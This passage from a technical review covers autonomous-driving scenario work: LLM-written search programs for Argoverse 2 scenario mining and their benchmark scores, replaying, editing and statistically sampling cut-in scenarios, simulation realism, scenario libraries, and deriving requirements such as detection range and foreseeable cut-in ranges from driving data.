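People compared each description with its code and then watched video clips of the matches. The final version of the paper, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2026), reports that the automatic step succeeded 70% of the time. Checking and correcting a program took about three minutes, and the whole job took 200 hours, which implies about 4,000 programs.

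Many of the faulty programs reversed a relation. For "bicycles in front of the car", the model wrote code that returned the car behind the bicycles. Others left out a condition that a person would take for granted. A program for "car following a bicyclist" looked for a moving car behind a moving bicycle in the same lane, so it included pairs travelling in opposite directions. A program for bicycles riding against the traffic returned every cyclist heading the opposite way to the ego vehicle, including those riding correctly on the other side of the road. These programs all run without an error message, so someone has to watch the clips to notice the mistake.

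The researchers also labelled 120 queries by hand for events that the functions could not express, and noted the weather and lighting in the validation and test logs.

### What the scores mean

The main score, HOTA-Temporal, runs from 0 to 100 and combines two measures. Detection accuracy (DetA) is the number of correct boxes divided by the number of boxes that are in the answer, in the search result or in both. Association accuracy (AssA) measures how well the software keeps each road user's boxes together in one track. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, give the formula:

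HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

The benchmark averages this over 19 tolerances for how far a box may be from its true position, and then over all the descriptions. Only the moments when the described scenario is happening count as correct. If a program finds the right car in exactly the right place, but only for the second half of its cut-in, both measures are 0.5 and the score is 50, so a score of 50 doesn't necessarily mean that the search missed half the scenarios.

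The scores below are for the 2025 queries on the same test logs. The middle column uses the same automatic detector and tracker throughout.

| Method | Automatic tracks | Human-labelled tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Return every road user | – | 13.3 |
| Return every road user of the right type | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| Compare image embeddings | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| Compare captions with the query | 20.2 | – |
| GPT-5 without the function library | 37.2 | – |
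| Program writing (RefProg) | 50.1 | 64.8 |
| Best entry in the 2025 challenge | 53.4 | – |

On automatic tracks, embedding search did worse than a baseline that returned every vehicle whenever the query mentioned one. Program writing did far better, though some of its lead over GPT-5 comes from the choice of model. RefProg scored 50.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but, according to Davidson, 42.3 with GPT-5. The function library therefore raised GPT-5's score by about five points. It also cut the cost of the test from $77.59 to $13.89, because the model wrote much less code.

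RefProg scores 14.7 points lower on automatic tracks than on human-labelled ones. Part of the drop comes from less accurate boxes, since a box 1 m out of place lowers the score even if the search picks the right car. But RefProg also becomes worse at detecting whether a scenario happens at all. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of logs with the scenario that it recognises and the share of logs without it that it rejects, falls from 81.1% on human-labelled tracks to 71.8% on automatic ones. Guessing gives 50%. Better tracks would therefore improve the search itself.

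A higher tracking score does not guarantee better search results. RefProg scored 41.7 with a tracker that scored 69.2 for ordinary tracking, but 48.1 with one that scored 63.6. A developer choosing a tracker for scenario search should therefore test the search as well.

The researchers produced the answers by running programs on the human-labelled tracks, so with those tracks the correct program would score close to 100 on nearly every query. Most of the missing 35 points must therefore be lost in translating the descriptions into code. Some of the loss comes from plain errors, such as a reversed relation, and some from ambiguous descriptions. For example, the function for "near" uses a limit of 10 m unless the program sets another one, and a description that only mentions a car near a pedestrian doesn't specify which distance the answer used.

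The benchmark also favours program writing, because 9,880 of the 10,000 queries started as combinations of the functions that RefProg uses. Engineers' own questions would probably more often involve something the functions don't cover.

### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 winner, Zeekr UMCV, had the language model process all the queries together so that it would treat them consistently. A second model then debugged the code. The runner-up, described in *Technical Report for Argoverse2 Scenario Mining Challenges on Iterative Error Correction* (Chen and Greer, 2025), sent error messages back to the model for up to five attempts. Its prompt also specified which road user belongs in which position in each function, to prevent reversed relations. The team corrected by hand any program that still failed, so its score of 52.4 includes some manual corrections.

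*SMc2f* (Chen and Greer, 2026) combines the two designs. It uses image embeddings to pick the five most promising of the overlapping three-second windows in each log, then runs the program only on tracks from those windows. It also gives the language model ten similar queries with programs that worked. A small network trained on matching descriptions and tracks then removes doubtful results. The embedding filter raised the score by 8.1 points, the examples by 3.0 and the final network by 1.9, bringing it to 53.1.

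SMc2f's score is close to the 2025 winner's 53.4, but the two aren't directly comparable because SMc2f was scored on the validation logs and the winner on the test logs. Chen and Greer's 2025 system, with no change to the method, scored 46.7 on the validation logs and 52.4 on the test logs. The baseline's score on the same validation logs also differed between their two papers, from 43.3 in the first to 40.2 in the second.

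The task was harder in the 2026 challenge. The organisers increased the number of hand-labelled visual events from 120 to 600 and matched every description with some logs that contain the scenario and some that don't (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2026, *RefAV* code repository). RefProg's test score fell from 50.2 on the 2025 leaderboard to 26.3. SM-Agent, which shares its name with the 2025 winner's system, scored 23.3.

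AutoMine, from the carmaker Xiaomi EV and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, came third with 36.4. Cao and colleagues added its parts one at a time on the validation logs:

| Version of AutoMine | HOTA-Temporal |
|---|---|
| Program writing with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 |
| + repaired tracks | 24.0 |
| + sturdier functions and functions that use images | 31.5 |
| + correction based on what the program finds | 34.0 |
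| + several wordings of each query | 35.0 |

The largest gain came from rewriting the existing functions and adding new ones. The rewritten functions use several frames instead of one, which makes them less sensitive to jitter. The new ones query a vision-language model about things that tracks don't contain, such as weather, traffic lights and road surface. AutoMine draws the road user's box on the full image instead of cropping the image, so the model also gets the surroundings. The team made both changes together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

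To correct a program, AutoMine runs it on some of the logs and gives the language model a summary of the results, including the types of road user found and the share of logs with no match. The summary makes it easy to spot errors such as a program for trucks that mostly returns cars. The most common mistakes were reversed relations, limits so strict that nothing matched, and the wrong type of road user.

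Deng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge*, used one session of a coding agent to look up the functions and write the programs, and another to review them. A vision-language model then looked at frames from each log to judge whether the event had happened, and the software discarded the result if the model answered no. The system scored 27.9, only 1.6 points above RefProg. Its balanced accuracy for whole logs was slightly lower than RefProg's, at 69.3% against 70.5%, so the overall system was no better at deciding whether an event happened. A check like this can remove false matches, but it also removes real ones when the model wrongly answers no.

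The fairest comparison is between each system and a baseline on the same queries and logs:

| System | Queries and logs | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeekr UMCV | 2025, test | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| Chen and Greer (2025) | 2025, test | 52.4 | 50.2 |
| Chen and Greer (2025) | 2025, validation | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| SMc2f | 2025, validation | 53.1 | 40.2 |
| HYU_OASIS, the 2026 winner | 2026, test | 38.5 | 26.3 |
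| AutoMine | 2026, test | 36.4 | 26.3 |
| Claude Code pipeline | 2026, test | 27.9 | 26.3 |

All these systems used models released before June 2026, and newer ones may write better programs.

### Language search on company data

Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software, worked with researchers from Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg to try language search. In *An Empirical study on LLM-based Log Retrieval for Software Engineering Metadata Management*, Sun, Jin and Staron (2025) explain that developers usually search logs with database queries, which require them to know the names of the recorded signals. Some of these names are more than 150 characters long.

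The team used 1,473 public 20-second recordings. A vision-language model described each video in words, and ordinary software did the same for signals such as speed and location. The system then ranked the recordings by how similar their descriptions were to a search query. It seemed to work well for "driving in the tunnel" but poorly for a lane marking that changes from dashed to solid at a tunnel exit. A search for pedestrians in France also returned recordings whose descriptions included "no pedestrians".

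The recordings had no labels to check the results against, so the team couldn't measure how many matches were right or how many it had missed. Instead, it looked at sample frames and the spread of the similarity scores. A wide spread suggests that the system can tell recordings apart, but the system could still rank the wrong ones first.

Uber sponsored the prizes for the 2026 Argoverse challenge. In NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge* (2026), entrants search for driving situations using descriptions that may include causes, such as one car braking because another cut in. NVIDIA closed its leaderboard on 20 November 2026. These competitions show which capabilities companies want, but they don't measure how well language search works on the companies' own logs.

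### Weather, distance, time and wording

Tracks contain no information about rain, darkness or the colour of a traffic light, so RefProg can't search for cut-ins that happen in the rain. AutoMine checks the weather in a single front-camera image per log. This is reasonable for a 15-second log, but an hour-long drive would need repeated checks.

The benchmark ignores everything more than 50 m from the ego vehicle, although Argoverse 2 has labels up to 150 m away. Davidson and colleagues chose this limit because detectors and trackers still struggle with distant objects. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 50 m in 1.7 s, so more distant events matter on a motorway, but the benchmark would leave out a van that pulls in 60 m ahead. Its scores therefore give little idea of how well these systems would find such events.

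The programs are also slow to run. Chen and Greer measured 42.7 s for one query on one log with the baseline and 24.4 s with SMc2f, on one graphics processor. At the faster speed, searching 1,000 hours of driving for a single query would take about 68 days. Many processors can share the work, and the model needs to write the program only once per query, but Davidson and colleagues considered their method too slow for practical use. Embedding search is much faster because it does most of the computing in advance.

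Small changes in wording can also change the results. When AutoMine rewords a query, its instructions forbid swapping "passing" for "overtaking", "stopped" for "parked" or "changing lanes" for "merging". Engineers typing their own queries have no such safeguard, so two people looking for the same cut-in might type "car merging ahead of us" and "car cutting us off" and get different clips.

### Finding examples and counting them

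An engineer looking for examples can discard the wrong clips, but counting how often a scenario occurs requires a much more accurate search, especially when the scenario is rare. Suppose a search finds 72% of the logs that contain a scenario and rejects 72% of those that don't, for a balanced accuracy of 72%, about RefProg's level in 2025. If 1,000 of 100,000 logs contain the scenario, the search would return 720 of them along with 27,720 logs without it, so the count would be about 28 times the true number.

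Another problem with embedding search is that it ranks everything by similarity, so someone has to choose a cutoff. Davidson and colleagues' version keeps the top 10% of scores for each query, so it would return about as many matches for a rare event as for a common one. The number of matches would therefore be a poor measure of how often either happens.

Unlike a hand-written rule, a search can also change when the developer switches to a newer model. The new model may write a different program for the same words, for instance by taking "close" to mean 20 m instead of 30 m, and the measured cut-in rate would then change even if traffic hadn't. To avoid this, an engineer can save the model's code as a fixed rule after adding the missing check for cut-outs.

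## Turning recorded events into test scenarios

A search of the logs returns clips a few seconds long, such as one of a cut-in. To turn a clip into a test, engineers can replay it with new software, edit it, sample new versions from the statistics of many similar events, or have a model generate the traffic.

### Replaying the log

The simplest replay is open-loop testing, in which the software processes the recorded sensor data and plans a path but never controls the car. This suits a function that only detects or warns, but it makes a planned path hard to judge. Early benchmarks measured the planned path's distance from the human driver's path, which can be misleading. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example based on a drive recorded at 100 km/h. A car that stays safely in its lane at 70 km/h is 18.75 m from the recorded path on average, while one that swerves 1.8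 m off the road is 0.9 m away.

In a closed-loop test, the software steers and brakes a simulated car, and its decisions affect what the sensors measure next. Replay becomes unreliable here as soon as the ego vehicle departs from the recording, because the other road users don't react. Suppose the recording driver braked gently and ended up 7.5 m behind the car that cut in and 25 m ahead of a van. The ADS under test keeps a 40 m gap, so it drops back a further 32.5 m. A real van driver would slow down too, but the replayed van keeps to its recorded positions and drives into the back of the ego vehicle. If the ADS instead closes the gap before the other car changes lanes, that car still moves over at the recorded moment and hits the ego vehicle from the side.

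Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, tested four driving models in 656 simulated drives based on real recordings. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements exactly, 195 drives ended in a collision that was not the model's fault, and 98% of these were rear-end collisions. The number fell to nine when the other vehicles followed their recorded routes but braked for anything in their path. Collisions that were the model's fault rose from 113 to 139, which could be chance.

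Baidu found a similar effect with its robotaxi software. According to *Apollo World* (2026), 92.3% of simulated scenes ended without a collision under replay and 98.9% with reactive traffic. But the simulated drivers may be more accommodating than real ones, because Baidu trained them with penalties for collisions and a backup planner can take over when they are about to cause one. In a set of busy scenes, the ego vehicle's collision rate was 2.1% with the most cautious simulated drivers, 3.8% with the default ones and 15.6% with the most aggressive.

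A developer therefore needs evidence that simulated drivers react as real ones do. Li and colleagues did not test this for their simulated drivers. A close match to recorded traffic is not enough evidence, because *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) reports that some models that matched the logs more closely were no better, or were worse, at responding when the ego vehicle did something new.

Replaying a recorded event in simulation can change the result even when the software is the same. For *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving* (2019), Wagner, Groh and colleagues recorded an automated BMW prototype at 100 km/h as a car cut in and braked. The prototype's sensors placed the other car about 1.4 m too far away and registered its changes of speed late. To simulate the event, the researchers converted the recording into a smooth, physically consistent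 path, which removed the delay. The simulated prototype reacted about a second earlier and began to change lane, although the real one had only braked. The distance error accounts for only 0.05 s of the difference. The researchers concluded that the simulation needed to reproduce the sensors' errors as well as the traffic.

### Editing the log

Engineers can make a test harder by moving the other car or changing its speed. Both edits below halve the time to collision, but they don't make the test equally hard:

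| Version of the cut-in | Gap | Other car's speed | Time to collision | Braking needed to avoid contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 20 m | 25 m/s | 4 s | 0.6 m/s² |
| Moved 10 m closer | 10 m | 25 m/s | 2 s | 1.25 m/s² |
| Slowed by 5 m/s | 20 m | 20 m/s | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² |

The braking figures assume that the ego vehicle reacts at once.

An edited car's motion must still be realistic. If an engineer shifts a few points of its path but leaves the times unchanged, its speed may jump. Wagner and colleagues dealt with this by moving points only near the lane crossing and then fitting a new smooth path. They produced 300 versions of their cut-in, most of them about as risky as the simulated original. A few were outliers, and they didn't check whether the new paths resembled real driving. Edits must also account for surrounding traffic, since a car moved 10 m back could overlap a truck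 that was next to it.

Editing also doesn't show how likely each version is. De Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* that without probabilities, nobody can use the tests to estimate how the vehicle would perform on the road.

### Sampling new cut-ins from many recorded ones

To estimate probabilities, engineers measure the same parameters in many events of one category. Suppose a library contains six cut-ins, the fifth of which is the running example. The other values are invented:

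| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego speed (m/s) | 12 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 33 |
| Gap (m) | 7 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 26 |
| Gap ÷ ego speed (s) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

Drivers leave more room at higher speeds. *Processing and Analyzing Real-World Driving Data* (2025) reports that in real recordings, the median gap was larger at higher ego-vehicle speeds when a slower vehicle appeared ahead.

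An engineer who draws the speed and the gap separately loses the connection between them. Only six of the 36 possible pairs were recorded. One draw in nine combines a speed of at least 30 m/s with a gap of 9 m or less, such as 33 m/s with 7 m. Nothing like that occurs in the data, so an ADS that fails such a test may have failed in a situation drivers don't create. Another draw in nine combines a speed of 15 m/s or less with a gap of at least 20 m, which is too easy to be of much use.

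A joint estimate keeps the pairs together. De Gelder and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which places a small hill of probability on each recorded event and averages the hills:

f(x) = (1/N) × Σ K_H(x − xᵢ)

K_H(u) = |H|^(−1/2) × K(H^(−1/2) u)

K(u) = (2π)^(−d/2) × exp(−½‖u‖²)

Here xᵢ is the speed and gap of cut-in i, N is the number of cut-ins (six) and d is the number of parameters (two). K is the bell-shaped Gaussian curve. The bandwidth matrix H sets the width and tilt of the hills, and |H| is its determinant.

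To draw a new cut-in, software picks one of the six at random and shifts its speed and gap by small random amounts. Starting from cut-in 5, it might produce a plausible cut-in that nobody recorded, with a speed of 31 m/s and a gap of 18.5 m. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s for speed and 1.5 m for the gap, fewer than one draw in 100 million has a speed above 28 m/s and a gap below 10 m.

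With six events, that tiny probability reflects the small sample as much as real traffic. Some drivers do cut in 8 m ahead at 30 m/s, and engineers need far more data for a stable estimate. If the bandwidth is too small, the samples are nearly copies of the recorded events. If it is too large, some samples are physically impossible. With a standard deviation of 6 m for the gap, for example, about 3% of samples would have a negative gap, with the two cars overlapping.

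Engineers can also fix one parameter and sample the rest, for instance to test only cut-ins at 30 m/s. *Constrained Sampling from a Kernel Density Estimator to Generate Scenarios* (De Gelder, Cator and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm for this. Another way to preserve the relationships between parameters is to fit a distribution to each one separately, then fit a function, called a copula, that describes how they vary together. In the simplest version, a single number describes how two parameters vary together. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies this version to a driving example. *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (2025) covers a more flexible version, but its data contain only critical situations, so the probabilities don't apply to ordinary traffic.

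Speed and gap alone leave out much of what happened. If the car in the cut-in braked at 1 m/s² during its 5 s lane change, it would finish at 20 m/s, and a test that kept it at 25 m/s would halve the closing speed. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, studied the effect of such simplifications on 362 cut-ins from the highD drone recordings. Using four models of a braking driver, they simulated each cut-in at ten starting distances, once with the recorded movement and once with a simplified version. One simplification, from UN Regulation 157 on the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, kept the other car's forward and sideways speeds constant. The choice of parameters significantly changed which simulations failed, and the size of the change depended on the driver model and the pass/fail criterion. Some other simplifications came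 closer to the results with the recorded movement.

As parameters are added, the data become too sparse to estimate a joint distribution. A cut-in described by 50 speeds, 50 sideways positions and two fixed values has 102 parameters. De Gelder, Hof and colleagues compress such descriptions with singular value decomposition, a method that finds the main ways the recorded events differ from their average. Each event is then approximated by the average plus different amounts of a few of these patterns, and the amounts are the new parameters. Engineers might keep enough patterns to account for 95% of the variation. After sampling new cut-ins, they still have to choose which to run.

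### Generating traffic with models

A fixed path for the other car can't describe situations that depend on how the ego vehicle responds. Queiroz, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-Based Testing*, could effectively express only four of 18 two-vehicle scenarios from the US pre-crash typology with fixed paths. They then built a simulated driver that chooses manoeuvres by rules the tester sets and plans its own path. It handled all 18 except one variant.

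A learned traffic model gets its behaviour from recordings instead. Apollo World's model trained on roughly 700 million frames of ordinary driving and a further 500 million chosen for the interactions they contain. At each step, it selects a short movement for every road user from a list of 2,048 for that type of road user, based on the road, the other road users and the ego vehicle's latest action. A separate model places new road users on the map. When it filled empty roads, 2.4% of the vehicles it placed overlapped another road user, so a developer would need to filter the results before using them as tests.

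Queiroz and colleagues warn that recordings contain few driving mistakes and near-crashes, so models trained on them will seldom produce the situations testers most want. Such models also transfer poorly to unfamiliar roads.

Language models can draft a scenario file from a sentence such as "a car cuts in 20 m ahead and brakes". As with search programs, someone has to check the file for mistakes such as reversed relations before adding it to the library.

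### Recreating the sensor data

Many simulations skip the sensors and give the driving software a list of road users with their positions and speeds. This tests the software's decisions but not whether it would have detected the car that cut in. To test both, engineers need images and laser points that match the ego vehicle's position wherever it goes.

Recorded sensor data are real, but they show the scene only from the positions where the recording car drove. Simulators such as CARLA calculate images from hand-built 3D models. Engineers can put the simulated car anywhere, but the images look different from real ones, and good models take a lot of work to build.

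Neural reconstruction builds the 3D scene from the log. Gaussian splatting, a common version, represents the scene as a very large number of soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered images match the recorded ones. It can then render the scene from a slightly different position. *Cam2Sim* (2026) combines this with CARLA. In a test on one urban scenario, a camera-based driving model behaved more like it did on the real road when given reconstructed images than when given CARLA's own.

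According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), NVIDIA's open-source simulator AlpaSim renders new camera images from the simulated car's position at every step. KE:SAI is running a competition on it with NVIDIA and the Hong Kong research group OpenDriveLab. The hidden tests cover thousands of scenes from ten countries, and entries should produce a new plan every 0.1 s. AlpaSim's reconstructions are accurate only near the recorded path, according to *Argus* (2026), so the simulator keeps the car within 4 m of that path. The other road users move as they did in the recording, so the replayed van would still hit an ADS that dropped back too far.

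Li and colleagues measured how far a simulated car could move from its recorded path before its software had trouble detecting other road users. One driving model kept at least 94% of its detection accuracy up to 3 m away. Another kept 96% at 2 m but only 88% at 3 m. A 3.5 m lane change, an obvious way to avoid the car cutting in, would take the ego vehicle beyond both distances. With reactive traffic, only 64% of the collisions that were the model's fault happened where the researchers trusted the images. In the rest, the rendering may have contributed.

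Even on the recorded path, reconstruction made detection harder. The first model's accuracy score fell from 0.38 on real images to 0.265 on rendered ones. Edited scenes add another source of error because the inserted car also has to look right. *RECAST* (2026) tested a driving model with inserted cars that cut in, approached head-on or stood still, and the model's results changed with the method used to render those cars.

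### Comparing simulated and real results

A simulator that is too easy gives engineers false confidence, and a faulty one sends them after problems that don't exist on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. More realistic images, for example, don't prove that a car would get the same test results in simulation as on the road.

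Some comparisons are encouraging. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, paired real drives with reconstructions of the same events in an internal simulator. The simulated and real values had a correlation above 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and the distance from the lane centre. The researchers used this to get more out of a small number of real drives. They averaged the real results, then adjusted the average according to how the simulated versions of those events compared with a larger set of simulations. The variance of the adjusted estimate is:

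Var = (1/n) × (1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²) × Var(F)

Here n is the number of real events, k is the number of extra simulated ones, ρ is the correlation and Var(F) is the variance of the real results. With 138 real events at junctions and 781 simulated ones, the estimate of the closest distance was as precise as one from 807 real events alone. The method depends on a good simulator. In another test, on a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulations barely helped until the researchers trained a model to relate them to the real results.

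Luo and colleagues note that good average performance can hide rare, dangerous failures. Simulators also differ in which failures they produce. *SimFusion* (2026) ran the same scenarios in two simulators of different fidelity. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware, and 62.3% for another, FrenetiX. Most of the matches were passes, and the driving system failed in both simulators in only 1.7% of all scenarios. A developer could therefore get a different list of failures depending on the simulator.

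Brakes and steering are another source of error. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found persistent differences between simulation and physical tests of a small-scale vehicle, partly because of how the vehicle carried out commands. In the cut-in, if real brakes took 0.3 s longer to respond than simulated ones, the ego vehicle would lose another 1.5 m of its 20 m gap.

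In late 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, a specification for judging simulators. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that it assesses how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. The specification can support applications under UN Regulation 185, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. The regulation is part of the new global rules for automated driving systems, which require manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible. Wayve, a British developer that contributed to the specification, hopes future versions will cover the latest simulation methods. Developers such as Waymo also compare simulations with closed-track tests.

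### Storing and exchanging scenarios

A library entry needs enough information to run the test, find it again and trace it to its source. For the cut-in, it could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| OpenDRIVE file | The road: a straight motorway with three lanes |
| OpenSCENARIO file | Starting positions and speeds, and the other car's lane change |
| Parameters | Gap 20 m; ego speed 30 m/s; other car's speed 25 m/s; lane change lasting 5 s |
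| Tags | "Changing lane left", "motorway", "daytime" |
| Source | Log number, start and end times, versions of the labels and search rules |

ASAM maintains both file formats. The source details let engineers return to the images if a result looks odd, or recalculate the gap if someone corrects the labels. If the developer later has to delete a recording, the details also help it find every scenario made from that recording.

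An OpenSCENARIO file can leave some values open. *Finding Needles in Haystack* (2023) describes a cut-in with open parameters for the distance between the cars, their speed difference and the time at which the lane change starts. If the ADS slows down before then, the gap will be larger than planned. Engineers can instead start the lane change when the gap reaches a set distance, such as 20 m.

In *Collection of Requirements and Model-based Approach for Scenario Description*, Braun, Ries and colleagues (2021) prefer to store manoeuvres rather than exact paths. A curved path could come from a lane change or a bend in the road, and its coordinates fit only the place where the event happened. An engineer can reuse a manoeuvre such as "change one lane to the left over 5 s" on another motorway.

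Companies have automated much of the conversion. *Scenario Harvesting Using Automated Driving Toolbox and RoadRunner Scenario* (Koravadi, 2023) describes the process at Aptiv, a car-parts supplier. Software works out the ego vehicle's path from satellite and motion data, corrects it using detected lane lines and a map, and adds the other vehicles' tracks. It then exports an OpenSCENARIO file, which engineers check by playing it in a different program and comparing it with the windscreen video. Aptiv uses the files to test new software versions before release.

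### Shared libraries and why companies contribute little

A common format makes it possible to pool scenarios. Safety Pool, a database led by the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI, collects scenarios from different organisations. TNO keeps its StreetWise scenarios in another database. The EU-funded SUNRISE project worked on a single framework for accessing several databases.

Even so, companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) attributes this partly to the value of the data, which are expensive to collect and contain knowledge central to making vehicles safer. Sharing can be politically difficult even between teams in the same company. The paper recommends discussing which safety knowledge should be public, building tools that make sharing easier and helping companies recover the cost of preparing the data.

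A company could share the scenario files instead of the raw recordings. The files contain no faces or number plates and reveal less about its sensors. But the recipient couldn't check the labels against the images, and would need the company's mileage and its definition of a cut-in to calculate exposure.

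## Deriving system requirements from driving data

A library of recorded cut-ins shows what other drivers do, but engineers still have to decide how the ADS must respond, precisely enough to test. For each scenario category, they measure the parameters, decide which values a developer should expect, and state what the ADS must achieve within those values.

### The gap that a cut-in requires

The calculation starts with a model of how the vehicle responds. Suppose the ADS needs 1 s to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², while the other car holds its speed. The gap shrinks at the closing speed Δv for 1 s, then shrinks further while the ego vehicle slows to the other car's speed:

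gap needed = Δv × 1 s + Δv² ÷ (2 × 5 m/s²)

For an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s, this gives:

| Situation | Closing speed | Gap needed | Gap available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 25 m/s cuts in | 5 m/s | 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 m | 20 m |
| Car at 20 m/s cuts in | 10 m/s | 10 + 10 = 20 m | 15 m |
| Obstacle standing in the lane | 30 m/s | 30 + 90 = 120 m | Depends on the sensors |

The ADS has plenty of room for the car travelling at 25 m/s. Braking alone cannot prevent contact with the car travelling at 20 m/s, though it reduces the impact speed from 10 m/s to about 7 m/s. The gap closes by 5 m every half second, so an ADS that recognised the lane change half a second before the car entered its lane would have 20 m, just enough to avoid contact. Engineers can therefore derive two requirements from this event, one for braking and one for how early the software must recognise a lane change.

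The sensors have to recognise a stopped car at least 120 m ahead. This detection range rises to 180 m on a wet road where the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s². If fog cuts the detection range to 60 m, the same calculation gives a maximum speed of 20 m/s for the ego vehicle.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems on motorway-type roads, similarly ties the system's maximum speed to what the sensors can detect in current conditions. The stated detection range has to allow for wear over the vehicle's lifetime. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation permits, the model above gives a detection range of 167 m.

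### Which values are foreseeable

The formula shows which cut-ins the ADS can avoid, but not which ones it must be designed for. Regulation 157 forbids the system to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", but sets no numerical threshold for "foreseeable".

Nakamura and colleagues (2022) fitted a standard distribution to each cut-in parameter and kept the range that contains a chosen percentage of the values, for example 99%, according to *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023). This assumes that the parameters are independent, in which case keeping 99% of each of three parameters keeps about 97% of the cut-ins. But drivers leave more room at higher speeds, so the resulting range also contains combinations that hardly ever occur.

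The approach has had some influence. Japan's economy ministry, METI (2021), reports that its project with carmakers proposed ISO 34502, a standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, and contributed to the lane-keeping rules. The *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* from JAMA, the Japanese carmakers' association, has a chapter on deriving foreseeable ranges from real traffic. Drivers in one country may cut in differently from those in another, so *Logical Scenarios Parameterization for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, by Zlocki, Konig and colleagues, compares cut-ins and braking on Japanese and German highways.

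A fixed percentage also means different things on different roads. If a car meets five cut-ins an hour, leaving out the most extreme 1% ignores one every 20 hours. With 20 cut-ins an hour, it ignores one every five hours. De Gelder and Op den Camp therefore set a limit per hour of driving and choose the range to match it:

cut-ins per hour × share of cut-ins outside the range = threshold

The data came from 20 experienced drivers, who each drove a 50 km route of city streets, country roads and motorways six times. The 63 hours of driving contained 297 cut-ins, or 4.7 an hour. The range has to include 97.9% of cut-ins if at most 0.1 an hour may fall outside it, and 99.8% if the threshold is 0.01 an hour.

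They estimated the ranges first with kernel density estimation on all 297 events, the same method they use to sample new cut-ins, and then with extreme value theory, fitting a curve to only the most extreme 10%, about 30 events. The table shows the lowest foreseeable speed of the other car under each method, relative to the ego vehicle's speed. The last two columns apply that limit to an ego vehicle at 30 m/s, using the braking model above.

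| Method | Threshold | Slowest car, as a share of ego speed | Closing speed | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme value theory | 0.1 per hour | 81% | 5.7 m/s | 8.9 m |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.1 per hour | 70% | 9 m/s | 17.1 m |
| Extreme value theory | 0.01 per hour | 42% | 17.4 m/s | 47.7 m |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.01 per hour | 10% | 27 m/s | 99.9 m |

Engineers can thus derive a requirement of 9 m or 100 m from the same 63 hours of driving. Whichever method they use, the cut-in by a car travelling at 20 m/s, two-thirds of the ego vehicle's speed, is foreseeable only at the lower threshold.

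The figures for 0.01 an hour are much less certain. An event that happens once in 100 hours would probably not appear in 63 hours of recordings, so those limits depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. The data also mix road types. A car moving at a tenth of the ego vehicle's speed is more likely in a city queue than in front of a car doing 30 m/s. A developer of a motorway system should use only motorway cut-ins, which leaves even fewer events.

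The threshold matters just as much for following distance. The drives contained 1,300 events in which the lead vehicle braked. Kernel density estimation gave a hardest foreseeable average braking of 3.01 m/s² at a threshold of 0.1 an hour and 5.41 m/s² at 0.01 an hour. If the lead vehicle brakes steadily from 30 m/s to a stop, an ADS that reacts after 1 s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs a gap of about 4 m at the lower braking rate and 37 m at the higher one. The gap is much larger in the second case because the lead vehicle brakes harder than the ADS can.

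### What the ranges leave out

De Gelder and Op den Camp's third category, approaching a slower vehicle, shows how a range derived from driving data can miss an obvious danger. They found 291 such events. One range of the slower vehicle's speed that fits the 0.1 threshold starts at 50% of the ego vehicle's speed, and for 0.01 it starts at 13%. Both exclude a stationary car. At 30 m/s, these limits would require detection distances of about 38 m and 94 m, well short of the 120 m needed to stop. Yet approaching a slower or stationary vehicle accounts for more than a quarter of two-vehicle crashes in the United States, according to the paper. Engineers have to add stationary vehicles from crash records or ordinary knowledge, regardless of what the recordings contain.

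An event that is rare for one car can be frequent across a fleet. If 1,000 robotaxis each drive ten hours a day, an event that happens 0.01 times per hour of driving will happen 100 times a day across the fleet.

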